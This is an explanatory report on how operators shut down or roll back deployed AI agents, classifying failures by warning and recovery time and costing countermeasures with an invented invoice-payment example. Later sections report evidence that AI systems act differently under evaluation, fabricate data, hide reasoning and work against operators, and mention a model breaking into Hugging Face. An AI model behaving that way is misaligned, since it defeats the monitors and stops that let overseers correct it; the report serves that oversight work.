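# AI rollback and shutdown procedures when harm comes with little or no warning

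## How a deployed AI system is stopped or restored

Shutdown and rollback are the two main measures an operator can take when a deployed AI system starts to cause harm. Shutdown ends some or all of the system's ability to act. Rollback returns the system, or the data it changed, to an earlier version. Emergency shutdown is older than AI. Refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, as Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues note in *AI Kill Switches* (2026). AI agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them act through tools, accounts and files, are harder to stop in time because they act quickly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts the time for one action at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds, so the action may be over before a person has finished reading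 an alert.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out an early incident-response framework for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It has four phases:

- **Preparation:** the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, builds the tools and decides who may use them.
- **Monitoring and analysis:** staff and software gather data on the model in use and sort real incidents from false alarms.
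- **Execution:** the developer contains the incident, works on its cause and moves customers who depend on the model to a fallback.
- **Recovery and follow-up:** the developer decides whether to put the model back into service, compensates customers where it owes them something, and reviews what went wrong.

The phases largely overlap with the six stages of a traditional security plan, which IAPP's *AI incident response plans* lists as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. The 2023 framework applies only where the developer, or another upstream party, keeps control of access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues regard the restrictions as largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

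According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days later.

### The parts of a deployed system

A hypothetical company uses 200 AI agents to pay its suppliers' invoices. Each agent makes 3 payments a minute, averaging $500 each, so together they make 10 payments a second, worth about $5,000.

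A single payment passes through six parts of the system. When an invoice arrives, the agent software looks up the supplier in the company's stored data and sends the invoice, the record and the agent's instructions to the model. Servers run the model on that text using its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. The model outputs a structured request to pay a certain sum into a certain account. The agent software reads the request and calls a payment tool, which uses the company's banking credentials. The bank, an outside service, then moves the money. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in general-purpose agents: the software waits for an event, assembles a prompt, carries out the tool calls the model requests, feeds back the results and repeats until the task is complete or it reaches a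 step limit.

Withdrawing the **weights** prevents anyone from running that version of the model if the operator controls every copy. Restoring earlier weights changes only later outputs, so records that the faulty version wrote stay as they were. The earlier version may also share the flaw, and O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several past versions when a developer cannot tell whether a rollback would help. Even a successful rollback is hard to confirm. Engineers can often check a repair to ordinary software by running the failing case again, but a model may respond differently to the same input. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) therefore advises keeping the raw outputs from the incident.

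Switching off the **servers**, or cutting the connection to them, stops new output but does not cancel requests that the agent software has already passed on. If the model runs on a provider's machines, the invented company can close its own connection, but only the provider can turn the machines off. Ji and colleagues write that each level at which someone might intervene has an owner with technical control, who may not be the developer, and that an intervention can be as narrow as disconnecting one chip or as broad as disconnecting a data centre. Powerful systems also run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Switching the servers back on restores the service, but the fault also returns if nobody has changed anything else.

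Stopping the **agent software** prevents the model's outputs from turning into actions through that software, but work the agent has already handed on may continue. For example, the operations agent in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) can run scripts in separate sandboxes (closed-off environments for executing code) and delegate tasks to other agents. Pirch and colleagues describe agent software that regularly checks a queue of pending tasks and a set of timed triggers, so an operator who restarts it without clearing them may also restart the harmful task.

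Restoring the agent software includes restoring its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) records a case from May 2025 in which a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Restoring earlier model weights would not have removed the faulty instruction.

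Withdrawing **tools and credentials** (passwords, keys and access tokens) is often the most direct way to stop an agent, because it does not depend on what the model outputs next. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can still use its tools. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests a partial withdrawal, with the operator switching tools to read-only. The invented company's agents could then look up invoices but not pay them.

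A service that does not recheck permissions may keep accepting an agent after the operator has withdrawn its access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a customer-support agent relies on stored authorisation decisions and keeps access to functions that should require a fresh check each time. When the operator restores access, it should issue new credentials, because an intruder may have copied the old ones.

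Freezing the **stored data** prevents further changes but doesn't remove wrong entries. If the agents' memory contains a false account number, they will still send money to that account after a restart, even if their weights and software are sound. The Coalition for Secure AI's containment measures include resetting memory, quarantining data sources and disabling tools. Restoring a backup removes the false entries, but also every correct entry made since the backup. Clearing data can also destroy evidence. Pirch and colleagues class task queues, session histories and logs as temporary material that the agent does not strictly need, but an investigator needs them to reconstruct the failure.

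**Outside services** are beyond the operator's direct control. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article in Gulf News, gives the example of a payment: stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, and the business must find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The operator must then ask someone else to reverse the transaction, and sometimes no reversal is possible. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a user has obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulated it, containment of that incident has failed, although new restrictions may still prevent another.

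### One failure, from fault to repair

Suppose that an update to the invented company's agent software makes it read the account number from the wrong place on some invoices. The fault misdirects 20% of payments, or 2 payments a second, totaling $1,000. The update goes live a minute before the day's payments begin, while the agents are preparing them. The first sign of the fault appears fifty seconds later, when some prepared payments carry account numbers that do not match the supplier register. The company's loss depends on when a monitor raises an alarm and how long the halt takes after that.

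| Invented failure; event times in seconds from the first payment | Early alarm, fast stop | Late alarm, fast stop | Late alarm, slow stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fault goes live | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| First detectable sign | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Alarm | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Start of harm | Due at 0; avoided | 0 | 0 |
| Decision to stop | −2 | 4 | 3,590 |
| Halt | −1 | 5 | 3,600 |
| Warning time | 4 | −2 | −2 |
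| Response time | 3 | 3 | 3,598 |
| Margin | 1 | −5 | −3,600 |
| Money misdirected | $0 | $5,000 | $3.6 million |

**Warning time** is the time from the first alarm from the operator's monitors to the start of harm. It is zero if the two coincide and negative if the alarm comes later. A sign that no monitor detects gives no warning, so the ten seconds that the wrong account numbers sat in the prepared payments do not count as warning time until a monitor compares the numbers with the register.

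**Response time** runs from the same alarm until the harmful activity has stopped. It includes the time taken to decide and any delay before the order takes full effect. A dashboard showing no activity is poor evidence of a halt, because connected services may still be processing earlier instructions, as Gulf News warns.

The **margin** is warning time minus response time, and the operator avoids harm only if it is zero or more. Written out, the alarm cancels:

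margin = (start of harm − alarm) − (halt − alarm) = start of harm − halt

An earlier alarm therefore helps only if it leads to an earlier halt. In the slow case, if the monitor had raised the alarm six seconds sooner but staff had still not halted the system until the end of the hour, the loss would still have been $3.6 million. When the margin is negative, its size is how long the harm continues, and the invented company loses $1,000 per second.

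An AI system can do serious harm before anyone notices. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has excessive access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions, which delays detection. Microsoft notes that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

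OpenAI's revised procedure, as Axios describes it, requires responders to pause an agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That may be quick enough for an incident that builds slowly, because OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though this is the company's own estimate, made after the event. In the hypothetical payment service, where harm begins within seconds of the first sign, a 30-minute wait would cost $1.8 million.

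**Recovery time** runs from the end of the harmful activity until the service and the people it affected are back in an acceptable state. If the company stops the service after five seconds, it has 10 misdirected payments to trace, compared with 7,200 scattered among 28,800 correct ones after an hour. Recovery time continues until the last supplier receives its money, even if payments resume long before then. A complete halt also delays the 8 correct payments that the service would have made every second.

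### Why a stop needs a repair

*AIR* (2026) proposes a system for handling incidents inside an agent's own control loop. The paper separates containment, which halts or neutralises an unsafe condition, from recovery, which returns the environment to a safe state. Shutdown is a form of containment, while rollback is usually part of recovery. An operator can also use rollback to stop a faulty version by replacing it while the service keeps running.

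If the invented company reinstalled the previous agent software without first stopping payments, and the reinstallation took ten minutes, the agents would misdirect another $600,000. If it shut the agents down but restarted them on the same software, the losses would stop and then resume at $1,000 a second. The company therefore needs to stop payments first, then reinstall the earlier software before letting them resume. It must also correct its ledger and ask the banks to return the money, because reinstalling the software does neither.

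Published guidance differs on whether to preserve evidence or stop the harm first. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for forensic copies before containment, so that responders do not destroy evidence they will need. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping the ongoing harm first and prefers reversible steps. In the invented failure, every second spent copying costs another $1,000, which favours stopping first. A survey of attacks on agents, *SoK* (2026), offers a way to stop the agent without losing much evidence: revoking its credentials, blocking its outbound traffic, freezing its queues and taking snapshots of its sandboxes. The agent can then no longer pay anyone, but its memory, pending tasks and logs remain available for the investigation and repair.

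## Classifying systems by warning time and recovery time

An operator can classify the ways a system might fail by warning time and recovery time. Warning time determines whether a person or an automatic stop can act before harm begins, and recovery time determines how serious the failure is if neither does. A fault that gives no warning may be tolerable if the operator can undo its effects in ten minutes. With a week's warning, even a fault that would do permanent damage may be manageable.

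Risk managers commonly rank disruptions by likelihood and impact. In *Preparing for Disruptions Through Early Detection*, Sheffi (2015) added a third dimension, detection lead time, for companies and their supply chains. It is the time from when a company knows that a disruptive event will happen to when the event first affects the company. Lead time is positive for a hurricane, which forecasters see a few days ahead, and zero for a fire or an earthquake, which people recognise as it happens. It is negative for a contaminated product or a design defect that nobody discovers until well after it first affects the company. Companies may never discover some disruptions, such as industrial espionage.

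One of Sheffi's cases shows that the same accident can also have different recovery times. In 2008 a coal mine in Wyoming hired a crane to lift a 260-foot conveyor tube over three railway tracks. The railway company BNSF knew the date, halted its trains for the lift and sent two repair crews with four large tractors. The crane collapsed and dropped the tube across all three tracks, and BNSF learned of it by phone afterwards. Government investigators, who would not arrive for three days, wanted nothing moved until they had finished. BNSF persuaded them to let it shift the tube, did so in 21 minutes and had trains running normally the same day. Without the crews on site and permission to move the tube, the collapse would have closed the line for days.

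### The grid

Four bands of warning time and three of recovery time give twelve combinations. The bands are only a rough guide, because in any band the operator avoids harm only if the response finishes within the warning time.

| Warning time | Recovery in minutes | Recovery in days | Recovery in years or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Days** | Staff investigate in working hours and repair the fault | Staff correct the fault or pause the task before harm begins | Staff stop the system at the first credible sign and find the cause before restarting it |
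| **Minutes** | The person on call decides, and a rollback is usually enough | The person on call can stop the system without asking anyone | The system pauses by default unless the person on call rejects the alarm |
| **Seconds** | Automatic stop | Automatic stop, with an exposure limit in case it comes late | Automatic stop, with a person's approval before any irreversible action |
| **None or negative** | Frequent checks and a fast rollback | Staged release, exposure limits and a rehearsed repair | Limits or approval before the act, or no ability to perform it at all |

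With days of warning, people can handle most of the response, including checking whether the alarm is real, and a false alarm wastes little besides their time. With minutes, the operator has no time to find the right manager, so the person who receives the alarm needs the authority to act on it. With seconds, software has to decide. That is acceptable where stopping does little damage. Where stopping would itself hurt people, as it might in a hospital or a power grid, the operator also needs a safe state that the system can reach just as quickly.

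In the bottom row, the alarm comes too late to prevent harm, so most of the useful work happens before release. Problems in the left-hand cell are still fairly easy to fix. If a tool mislabels internal documents and nobody has relied on the labels yet, its operator can restore the previous version and run the job again. The right-hand cell is the hardest because the operator can neither act in time nor repair the result.

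Both axes have a counterpart in European AI policy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes "high velocity" and "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the traits that inform which systemic risks to consider. The code also lists the significance of the impact. The grid omits both significance and likelihood, so it can help an operator choose what kind of measure suits a failure, but not how much to spend on it.

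### Continuing harm and one-act harm

The bottom row contains two kinds of failure that need different treatment. Continuing harm grows for as long as the faulty system runs, so a late stop still helps. One-act harm is complete after a single action, so a later stop cannot reduce it. When harm begins before the halt, the losses are:

continuing harm: loss = rate of harm × time from start of harm to halt

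one-act harm: loss = the whole amount, whenever the halt comes

Suppose a hypothetical payment company gets no warning of a failure, and its engineers cut the response time from 12 seconds to 3. If a faulty update is misdirecting $1,000 a second, the loss falls from $12,000 to $3,000. If the failure is a single $2 million payment to a fraudster, the company loses $2 million either way. The classification puts both failures in the same category, even though the faster response reduces the loss only in the first.

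Whether a harm counts as a single act or as continuing depends partly on scale. Each misdirected payment of $500 is a one-act harm, and stopping the system does not recover payments already sent. The failure as a whole counts as continuing because it consists of many small acts and the operator can interrupt the series. A cap on the size of each action is therefore useful even when it prevents no errors, because the operator can stop the system before the full loss occurs.

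Some harm keeps growing after the system has halted because people outside the operator's control spread it. For example, a leaked file may pass from one reader to the next. For shutdown purposes, this counts as harm from a single act, since the system's part ended with the leak, but the recovery time may increase every hour.

### Adding up the response time

Response time has four parts:

response time = alarm delivery + decision + transmission of the stop + halting of work in progress

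Alarm delivery is the time the alarm takes to reach the person or system that decides what to do. After the decision, the order has to reach the agent software, the payment tool or the servers, and work in progress takes a further moment to finish or cancel. In the invented failure, the response took 3 seconds. Suppose that this was the average, divided as shown in the middle column below, and that each part has sometimes taken much longer.

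| Invented figures, in seconds | Average | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarm delivery | 0.5 | 2 |
| Decision, made by software | 1.5 | 6 |
| Transmission of the stop | 0.2 | 1 |
| Halting of work in progress | 0.8 | 3 |
| **Response time** | **3.0** | **12** |
| Warning time | 4 | 4 |
| **Margin** | **1** | **−8** |
| Money misdirected | $0 | $8,000 |

The company can still lose money even though its average response finishes a second before the warning time runs out, because some responses take longer than average. Suppose that the other three parts always take their average of 1.5 seconds in total, and that only the decision varies. Nine times in ten the decision takes 1 second, but the tenth time the software has to query the supplier register again, and the decision takes 6 seconds. The average decision is still 1.5 seconds and the average response is still 3. But one response in ten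 now takes 7.5 seconds, which is 3.5 seconds longer than the warning, and costs the company $3,500. Over many incidents the company loses an average of $350 per incident, whereas a calculation using only the average response time would give a loss of zero. The quick responses don't make up for the slow one, because they already prevent the whole loss and finishing earlier saves no more money.

The error is worse when a single action causes the harm. If the same delay lets a $2 million payment through one time in ten, the average loss is $200,000 per incident.

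Adding worst cases is reasonable because delays in the four parts are unlikely to be independent. An overloaded network delays both the alarm and the stop order, and the fault that triggered the alarm may have caused the overload. If each part were slow one time in ten and the delays were independent, all four would be slow together only once in 10,000 incidents, but shared causes would make this more frequent. The OPC Foundation also uses the worst case. It defines *safety function response time* for industrial control networks as the worst-case time from the sensor's activation to the safe state, with errors or failures present.

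The time a person may take to decide has no upper limit unless someone sets one, because the person may be asleep. A deadline with a default action, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, sets that limit.

### Where engineers start the clock

Safety engineers in two older industries compare the same kinds of interval, but they start measuring earlier. In the process industries, such as oil refining and chemical manufacturing, the usual term is process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, citing the international standard IEC 61508-2, defines it as the period from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not operate. A note to the definition adds that the safety system should respond fast enough under worst-case conditions.

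ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). A cautious margin is this minimum time minus the longest response time.

Sources differ on when process safety time starts. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts it at the trip point, the measured value at which the safety system is meant to act, because it may be impossible to establish when the original failure occurred. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, starts it at the failure and divides it into the time needed to reach the trip point and the time then available for a response. Dearden's process safety time is roughly the second of these parts, so a reader comparing figures has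 to check which definition the engineer used.

The hypothetical failure with the early alarm shows how these intervals relate to warning time. Its trip point is the first account number that doesn't match the supplier register.

| Clock starts at | Seconds until harm | Seconds until halt | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fault goes live (ISO 26262 and IEC 61508) | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Trip point (Dearden) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
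| Alarm (warning time and response time) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The margin is the same whichever starting point is used, provided that both intervals are measured from it. An engineer who mixed starting points by subtracting the 3-second response from the 60 seconds between fault and harm would report a margin of 57 seconds, when the actual margin is one second. The monitor took six seconds to raise the alarm after the first wrong account number appeared. Those seconds lengthen the response on Dearden's clock, but they shorten the warning when timing starts at the alarm.

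Dearden adds up the response times of the sensor, the logic that decides, and the "final element", often a valve, that carries out the action. A common rule of thumb is to keep the total below half the process safety time. The payment service would fail that test because it takes 9 seconds to get from trip point to halt, which is more than half of the 10 available. Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary, but explains that it allows for equipment slowing with age as valves stick and sensors foul. A response time that grows by 7% a year, compounded, doubles in ten years, so a system that starts at half the available time would by then use all of it. Dearden accepts a smaller margin where nothing is likely to slow down. The payment service could slow down even though software does not corrode, for instance if the company doubled the number of agents and the stop order had twice as many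 queues to clear. Dearden's remedy, which also suits software, is to measure the response time when the system is new, repeat the test in service, and act on any increase before it uses up the margin.

A total time is of limited use to an engineer responsible for one part. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) observes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to partition the interval but gives very little guidance on how. The consultancy Kenexis says in its podcast that process safety time is only partly helpful for setting equipment requirements, and proposes specifying a maximum equipment response time instead. The payment company could do the same by dividing its 4 seconds of warning into limits of 0.5 seconds for delivery, 1.5 for the decision (too short for a human to make it), 0.5 for transmission and 1 for halting, with 0.5 in reserve.

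Guidance on the process-industry standard IEC 61511, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), shows how specific such a requirement should be. One example is to close a particular valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a particular vessel reaches 100 bar. Under the guidance, the designer should also state how much action is enough. Cutting steam flow to below 10% within a minute may be enough for one hazard, while another needs a tight shut-off within a few seconds. An order to "stop the agents" is vague by comparison. For the payment service, a usable version would be that no payment instruction leaves for the bank more than 3.5 seconds after the alarm.

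### Two classifications made for AI

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes four indicators of whether human operators can intervene in time and applies them to several systems, including the Roomba robot vacuum. The last column of the table below applies the indicators to the invented service.

| Indicator | What it measures | Roomba | Invented payment service |
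|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Time from the AI's output to a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude | Seconds | Seconds |
| Observability | How well people can see the system's internal state, from 0 to 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Human attention | Hours of monitoring a day, or the gap between checks | Intermittent, weeks | 8 hours a day |
| Correctability | How easily an operator can manage an incident, from 0 to 5 | 5 | 4 |

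Williams and Yampolskiy use these scores to recommend safeguards. If the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, they recommend an oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless the effects are trivial. If correctability is low and the operator cannot take the system offline, they recommend a backup that does not use AI. They also note that people pay less attention to a system, and understand it less well, as it becomes more automated. The payment service's 8 hours a day may therefore be less useful than it appears.

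The indicators help explain why an operator may miss a warning, which a single figure for warning time does not. They are less useful for judging whether harm can be repaired. Correctability is high when an operator can switch the AI off without disruption or a backup can quickly take over. The payment service scores 4 because staff could pay suppliers by hand, and it would still score 4 if the bank could never return a misdirected payment. Because an AI that is easy to stop can still cause permanent harm, an operator who relied on correctability alone could mistake an irreversible failure for a mild one.

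Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers much larger failures and starts with how hard it is to recover from them. The paper uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". The extremely costly cases need plans for containment, removing the threat and recovery. A response plan can't help in the impossible cases, so Gruetzemacher recommends work in advance that would turn them into extremely costly ones, such as fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate.

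The extremely harmful cases divide again by cause. Accidental loss of control, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, calls for circuit-breakers. These are automatic stops that the operator installs beforehand and can reset quickly, like the halts that interrupt stock trading in a crash. Adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against its operators, calls for a series of increasingly severe measures. Each measure stays in place until the operators have verified that the threat is gone, because the system may be waiting for a quick reset.

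This taxonomy covers only part of the grid. It treats recovery as regaining control, which can happen while the damage remains. The payment company could regain full control by withdrawing the agents' credentials seconds after an irrecoverable payment of $2 million. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection out of scope, so the taxonomy has no general axis for warning, although it includes speed as a factor in accidental cases. Those cases range from a cascade too fast for human oversight to a dependence on AI that builds up over years.

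Gruetzemacher adds that automatic stops are generally unsuitable for the most severe class of response, shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. Systems in the "seconds" row of the grid therefore need an automatic stop whose consequences the operator can accept.

### Three failures of the payment service

The same 200 agents can fail in ways that belong in very different parts of the grid. All the figures here are invented.

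**Slow drift.** Suppliers gradually change the layout of their invoices, and the agents wrongly reject a growing share of them. The share starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. Staff pay the rejected invoices by hand and can keep up until the share reaches 0.5% on day 8. After that, payments start to run late. A monitor raises an alarm at 0.2% on day 2, which gives six days of warning. If staff need one day to correct the agents' instructions, the margin is five days. If they miss the day 8 deadline, the harm continues, and clearing the backlog takes days.

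**A bad update** causes the account-number fault. The alarm comes late, but the system can be stopped quickly. The harm is continuing, and recovery takes days because banks have to return the money.

**One large payment.** An agent accepts a forged invoice for $2 million. The bank transfers the money at once and cannot recall it. The company's reconciliation check finds the payment three days later, so the warning time is −3 days. The harm is one-act, and recovery is impossible. Halting the agents at that point would stop them from paying a second forged invoice but would not bring back the $2 million.

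| Invented failure | Warning time | Kind of harm | Recovery time | What limits the loss |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 6 days | Continuing | Days | Staff correct the instructions before payments run late |
| Bad update | −2 seconds | Continuing | Days | An automatic stop, followed by rollback and tracing |
| One large payment | −3 days | One-act | Never | A person's approval before the payment |

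Averaging warning and recovery times across these failures would be meaningless. A company that rated its payment service "moderate" on both would install a monitor and a rollback tool, which would deal adequately with the drift but do nothing about the forged invoice.

### Problems with the classification

Warning time depends on the monitor as well as the hazard. Sheffi argues that companies' lead time for the same event varies with their vigilance. An earthquake may strike a distant supplier without warning, but an alert customer can have weeks to prepare while goods already in transit continue to arrive. In the payment service, raising the drift alarm's threshold from 0.2% to 0.45% would delay the alarm to day 7, cut the warning to one day and leave no margin. Conversely, a monitor that raised the alarm six seconds sooner would move the bad update from the bottom row to the row above.

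The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives an industrial example of a monitor that measures the wrong variable. It advises against relying on a liquid-level sensor as a second defence against excess pressure, because the vessel might already have exceeded its pressure limit by the time the level rose. An operator should therefore classify each hazard together with its monitor, and reclassify them after changing either. Even then, a single figure for warning time is a simplification, because the delay before an alarm varies from one incident to the next.

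The start of harm can be just as uncertain. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that car makers can record when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. Similarly, the payment company could say that harm begins when the instruction goes to the bank, when the money leaves the account or when the supplier's invoice falls due, and those moments may be days apart. Choosing the latest would count time after the money had gone as warning time. The invented figures use the earliest, which is the safer choice if a payment might be irreversible.

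One system has many failure modes, so no single cell can describe it. The vehicle standard avoids this problem by classifying each hazardous event separately. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers assess how severe each event is, how likely people are to be exposed to it, and whether those involved could control the outcome. One of its examples is as narrow as a vehicle jerking when it starts to cross an intersection. The payment company can likewise keep a separate entry for each failure it has identified, with its own warning time, recovery time and stop. A measure that suits one failure may be useless for another, so the operator needs enough measures to cover them all.

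The classification still doesn't account for failures that nobody has identified, or for systems that conceal what they are doing. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) collects evidence that AI systems can change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, fabricate data to deceive an operator and hide their reasoning from researchers' inspection tools. This evidence shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. A monitor that depends on the system's own reports may raise no alarm if those reports are false. A failure that the operator had placed in the "days" row would then belong in the bottom row.

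Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually more often than all at once, which would leave time to notice it. They propose warning levels from 0, with no signs, to 5, where the means of control no longer work. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Such a scale could alert an operator to trouble that first appeared in someone else's system. However, it does not predict how long the step from one level to the next will take, so an operator cannot use it to calculate whether there is enough time to respond.

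A cautious classifier would assume no warning for every unidentified failure and for any failure whose only warning comes from the system itself. But this would put part of every AI system in the bottom right-hand cell, and the grid would no longer separate a payment agent from a spelling checker. They differ in how much damage they could do. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest estimating this without listing every fault, by imagining that a hostile person has taken over the AI component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. For the payment service, the damage would be roughly the amount of money that person could move with the agents' banking credentials before anyone checked.

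This estimate can also be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a Roomba could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. After they wrote that, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

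## Dividing money between prevention, response and recovery

An operator can spend money on prevention, such as testing an update before release, to make failures rarer, or on measures that make each failure cost less. Response spending pays for monitors, automatic stops and on-call staff, which shorten continuing harm. Exposure limits cap the loss from a single act. Recovery spending pays for backups, tracing tools and rehearsed repairs, which shorten the disruption after a halt and sometimes get money back. The savings from a measure depend on the failure and can range from millions to nothing.

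### Expected yearly cost

The average yearly cost of a failure, including what the operator spends to guard against it, is:

expected yearly cost = f × (A + h × S + c × R) + spending

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Failures per year |
| A | Immediate loss, complete as soon as harm begins |
| h | Harm rate, in dollars per second |
| S | Shortfall: response time minus warning time, in seconds, or zero if the response is quicker |
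| c | Cost per hour of recovery |
| R | Recovery time, in hours |

If the response finishes within the warning time, no harm occurs and the whole bracket is zero. Losses that recovery cannot reverse belong in A or h.

Spending more on a measure is worthwhile as long as each extra dollar lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. The table below shows how much one extra dollar a year saves when only one quantity in the formula changes at a time. L is the loss per failure, the whole bracketed term in the formula.

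| Extra dollar spent on | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Prevention | L × reduction in f |
| Response | f × h × reduction in S |
| Exposure limits | f × reduction in A |
| Recovery | f × (c × reduction in R + money recovered) |

An extra dollar for prevention, response or recovery is worth spending only if it saves at least $1. When a single act does all the harm, the harm doesn't grow during the response, so a faster response saves nothing unless it finishes within the warning time. Recovery spending saves nothing when the harm is irreversible, because it can't recoup the losses or repair the damage.

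The measures also reduce one another's value. A faster stop or a lower cap reduces L, so each failure prevented saves less. Better prevention reduces f, so the other measures apply to fewer failures.

### Two invented failures

Suppose the payment company releases a bad update once every two years, the update misdirects $1,000 a second, and staff take an hour to stop it. Each failure costs $3.6 million, so the expected loss is $1.8 million a year, excluding the cost of tracing the payments. Better testing that halved the number of bad updates would save $0.9 million a year. An automatic stop after 5 seconds would cut the loss to $5,000 per failure, or $2,500 a year, saving almost all of the $1.8 million. Once the company has that stop, better testing would save only another $1,250 a year, so a $500,000-a-year testing programme would be worth buying without the stop but not with it.

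If separate teams proposed the testing and the stop, and each calculated its saving without accounting for the other, together they would promise to save $2.7 million on a $1.8 million loss. The company has to calculate the second saving from the loss that remains after the first.

A faster response is worth paying for only while each second removed costs less than it saves. Removing a second saves f × h, or $500 a year, so spending $10,000 a year to remove one more is not worthwhile.

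A fast stop also reduces the cost of repair. If staff can trace 20 misdirected payments an hour, at $100 an hour, the 7,200 payments from an hour-long failure take 360 hours and cost $36,000. If the stop comes within 5 seconds, there are only 10 payments to trace, which takes half an hour and costs $50. With one failure every two years on average, software that doubled the speed of tracing would save $9,000 a year without the fast stop and $12.50 a year with it.

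The second failure is a mistaken payment of $2 million, which happens once in ten years without warning and costs an average of $200,000 a year. Stopping the agent faster would save nothing. A $50,000 cap on any payment an agent can make alone would cut the expected loss to $5,000 a year, saving $195,000, assuming staff catch the mistake in larger payments. Recovery saves only what the bank can recall, which would average $20,000 a year if the bank could recall the full sum one time in ten.

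| Invented measure, taken alone | Yearly saving, bad update | Yearly saving, mistaken payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halve the frequency | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Stop after 5 seconds | $1,797,500 | $0 |
| Cap each payment at $50,000 | $0 | $195,000 |
| Recover half the money | $900,000 | $0 if the payment is final |

If 400 invoices a year exceed the $50,000 cap and each approval takes $30 of staff time, the cap costs $12,000 a year. Lowering it to $10,000 would reduce expected losses by another $4,000, but if 4,000 invoices a year then needed approval, the cost would rise to $120,000.

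A company facing both failures expects to lose $2 million a year. The stop reduces this to $202,500, nearly all of it from the mistaken payment, and the cap then reduces it to $7,500. Any further measure against these two failures is worth buying only if it costs less than $7,500 a year.

The cap may also slow the losses enough for the stop to save part of the money. At 3 payments a minute, an agent that split the $2 million into 40 payments of $50,000 would need about 13 minutes to send them all.

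### Insurance and carelessness

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker made a similar distinction in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). They called spending that lowers the probability of a loss "self-protection" and spending that lowers its size "self-insurance". By these definitions, testing an update is self-protection, while the automatic stop, the cap and the repair tools are self-insurance.

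The two differ most for a company that could not survive the loss. Suppose the payment company has only $1.5 million in reserve. It could still go bankrupt if it halves the chance of the $2 million payment, but no single mistake could bankrupt it if it caps payments at $50,000. Expected loss misses this difference because it treats a certain loss of $200,000 a year as equal to a one-in-ten chance each year of losing $2 million.

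Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance, the kind a company buys from an insurer, is a substitute for self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss. A company whose insurer reimburses misdirected payments has less reason to buy a faster way to stop its AI. But market insurance and self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, can be complements. A company that buys insurance may also spend more on prevention, depending on whether doing so lowers its premium.

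The blog Healthcare Economist explains this using the actuarially fair price, at which an insurer breaks even on average. If the probability of a loss is p, each extra dollar the company has after a loss costs it p/(1 − p) dollars in a year without one. That price is about 11 cents at a probability of 10% and about 5 cents at 5%, so a company that takes more care pays less. If the insurer cannot observe that care, the price stays the same and the company has less reason to prevent losses, which economists call moral hazard.

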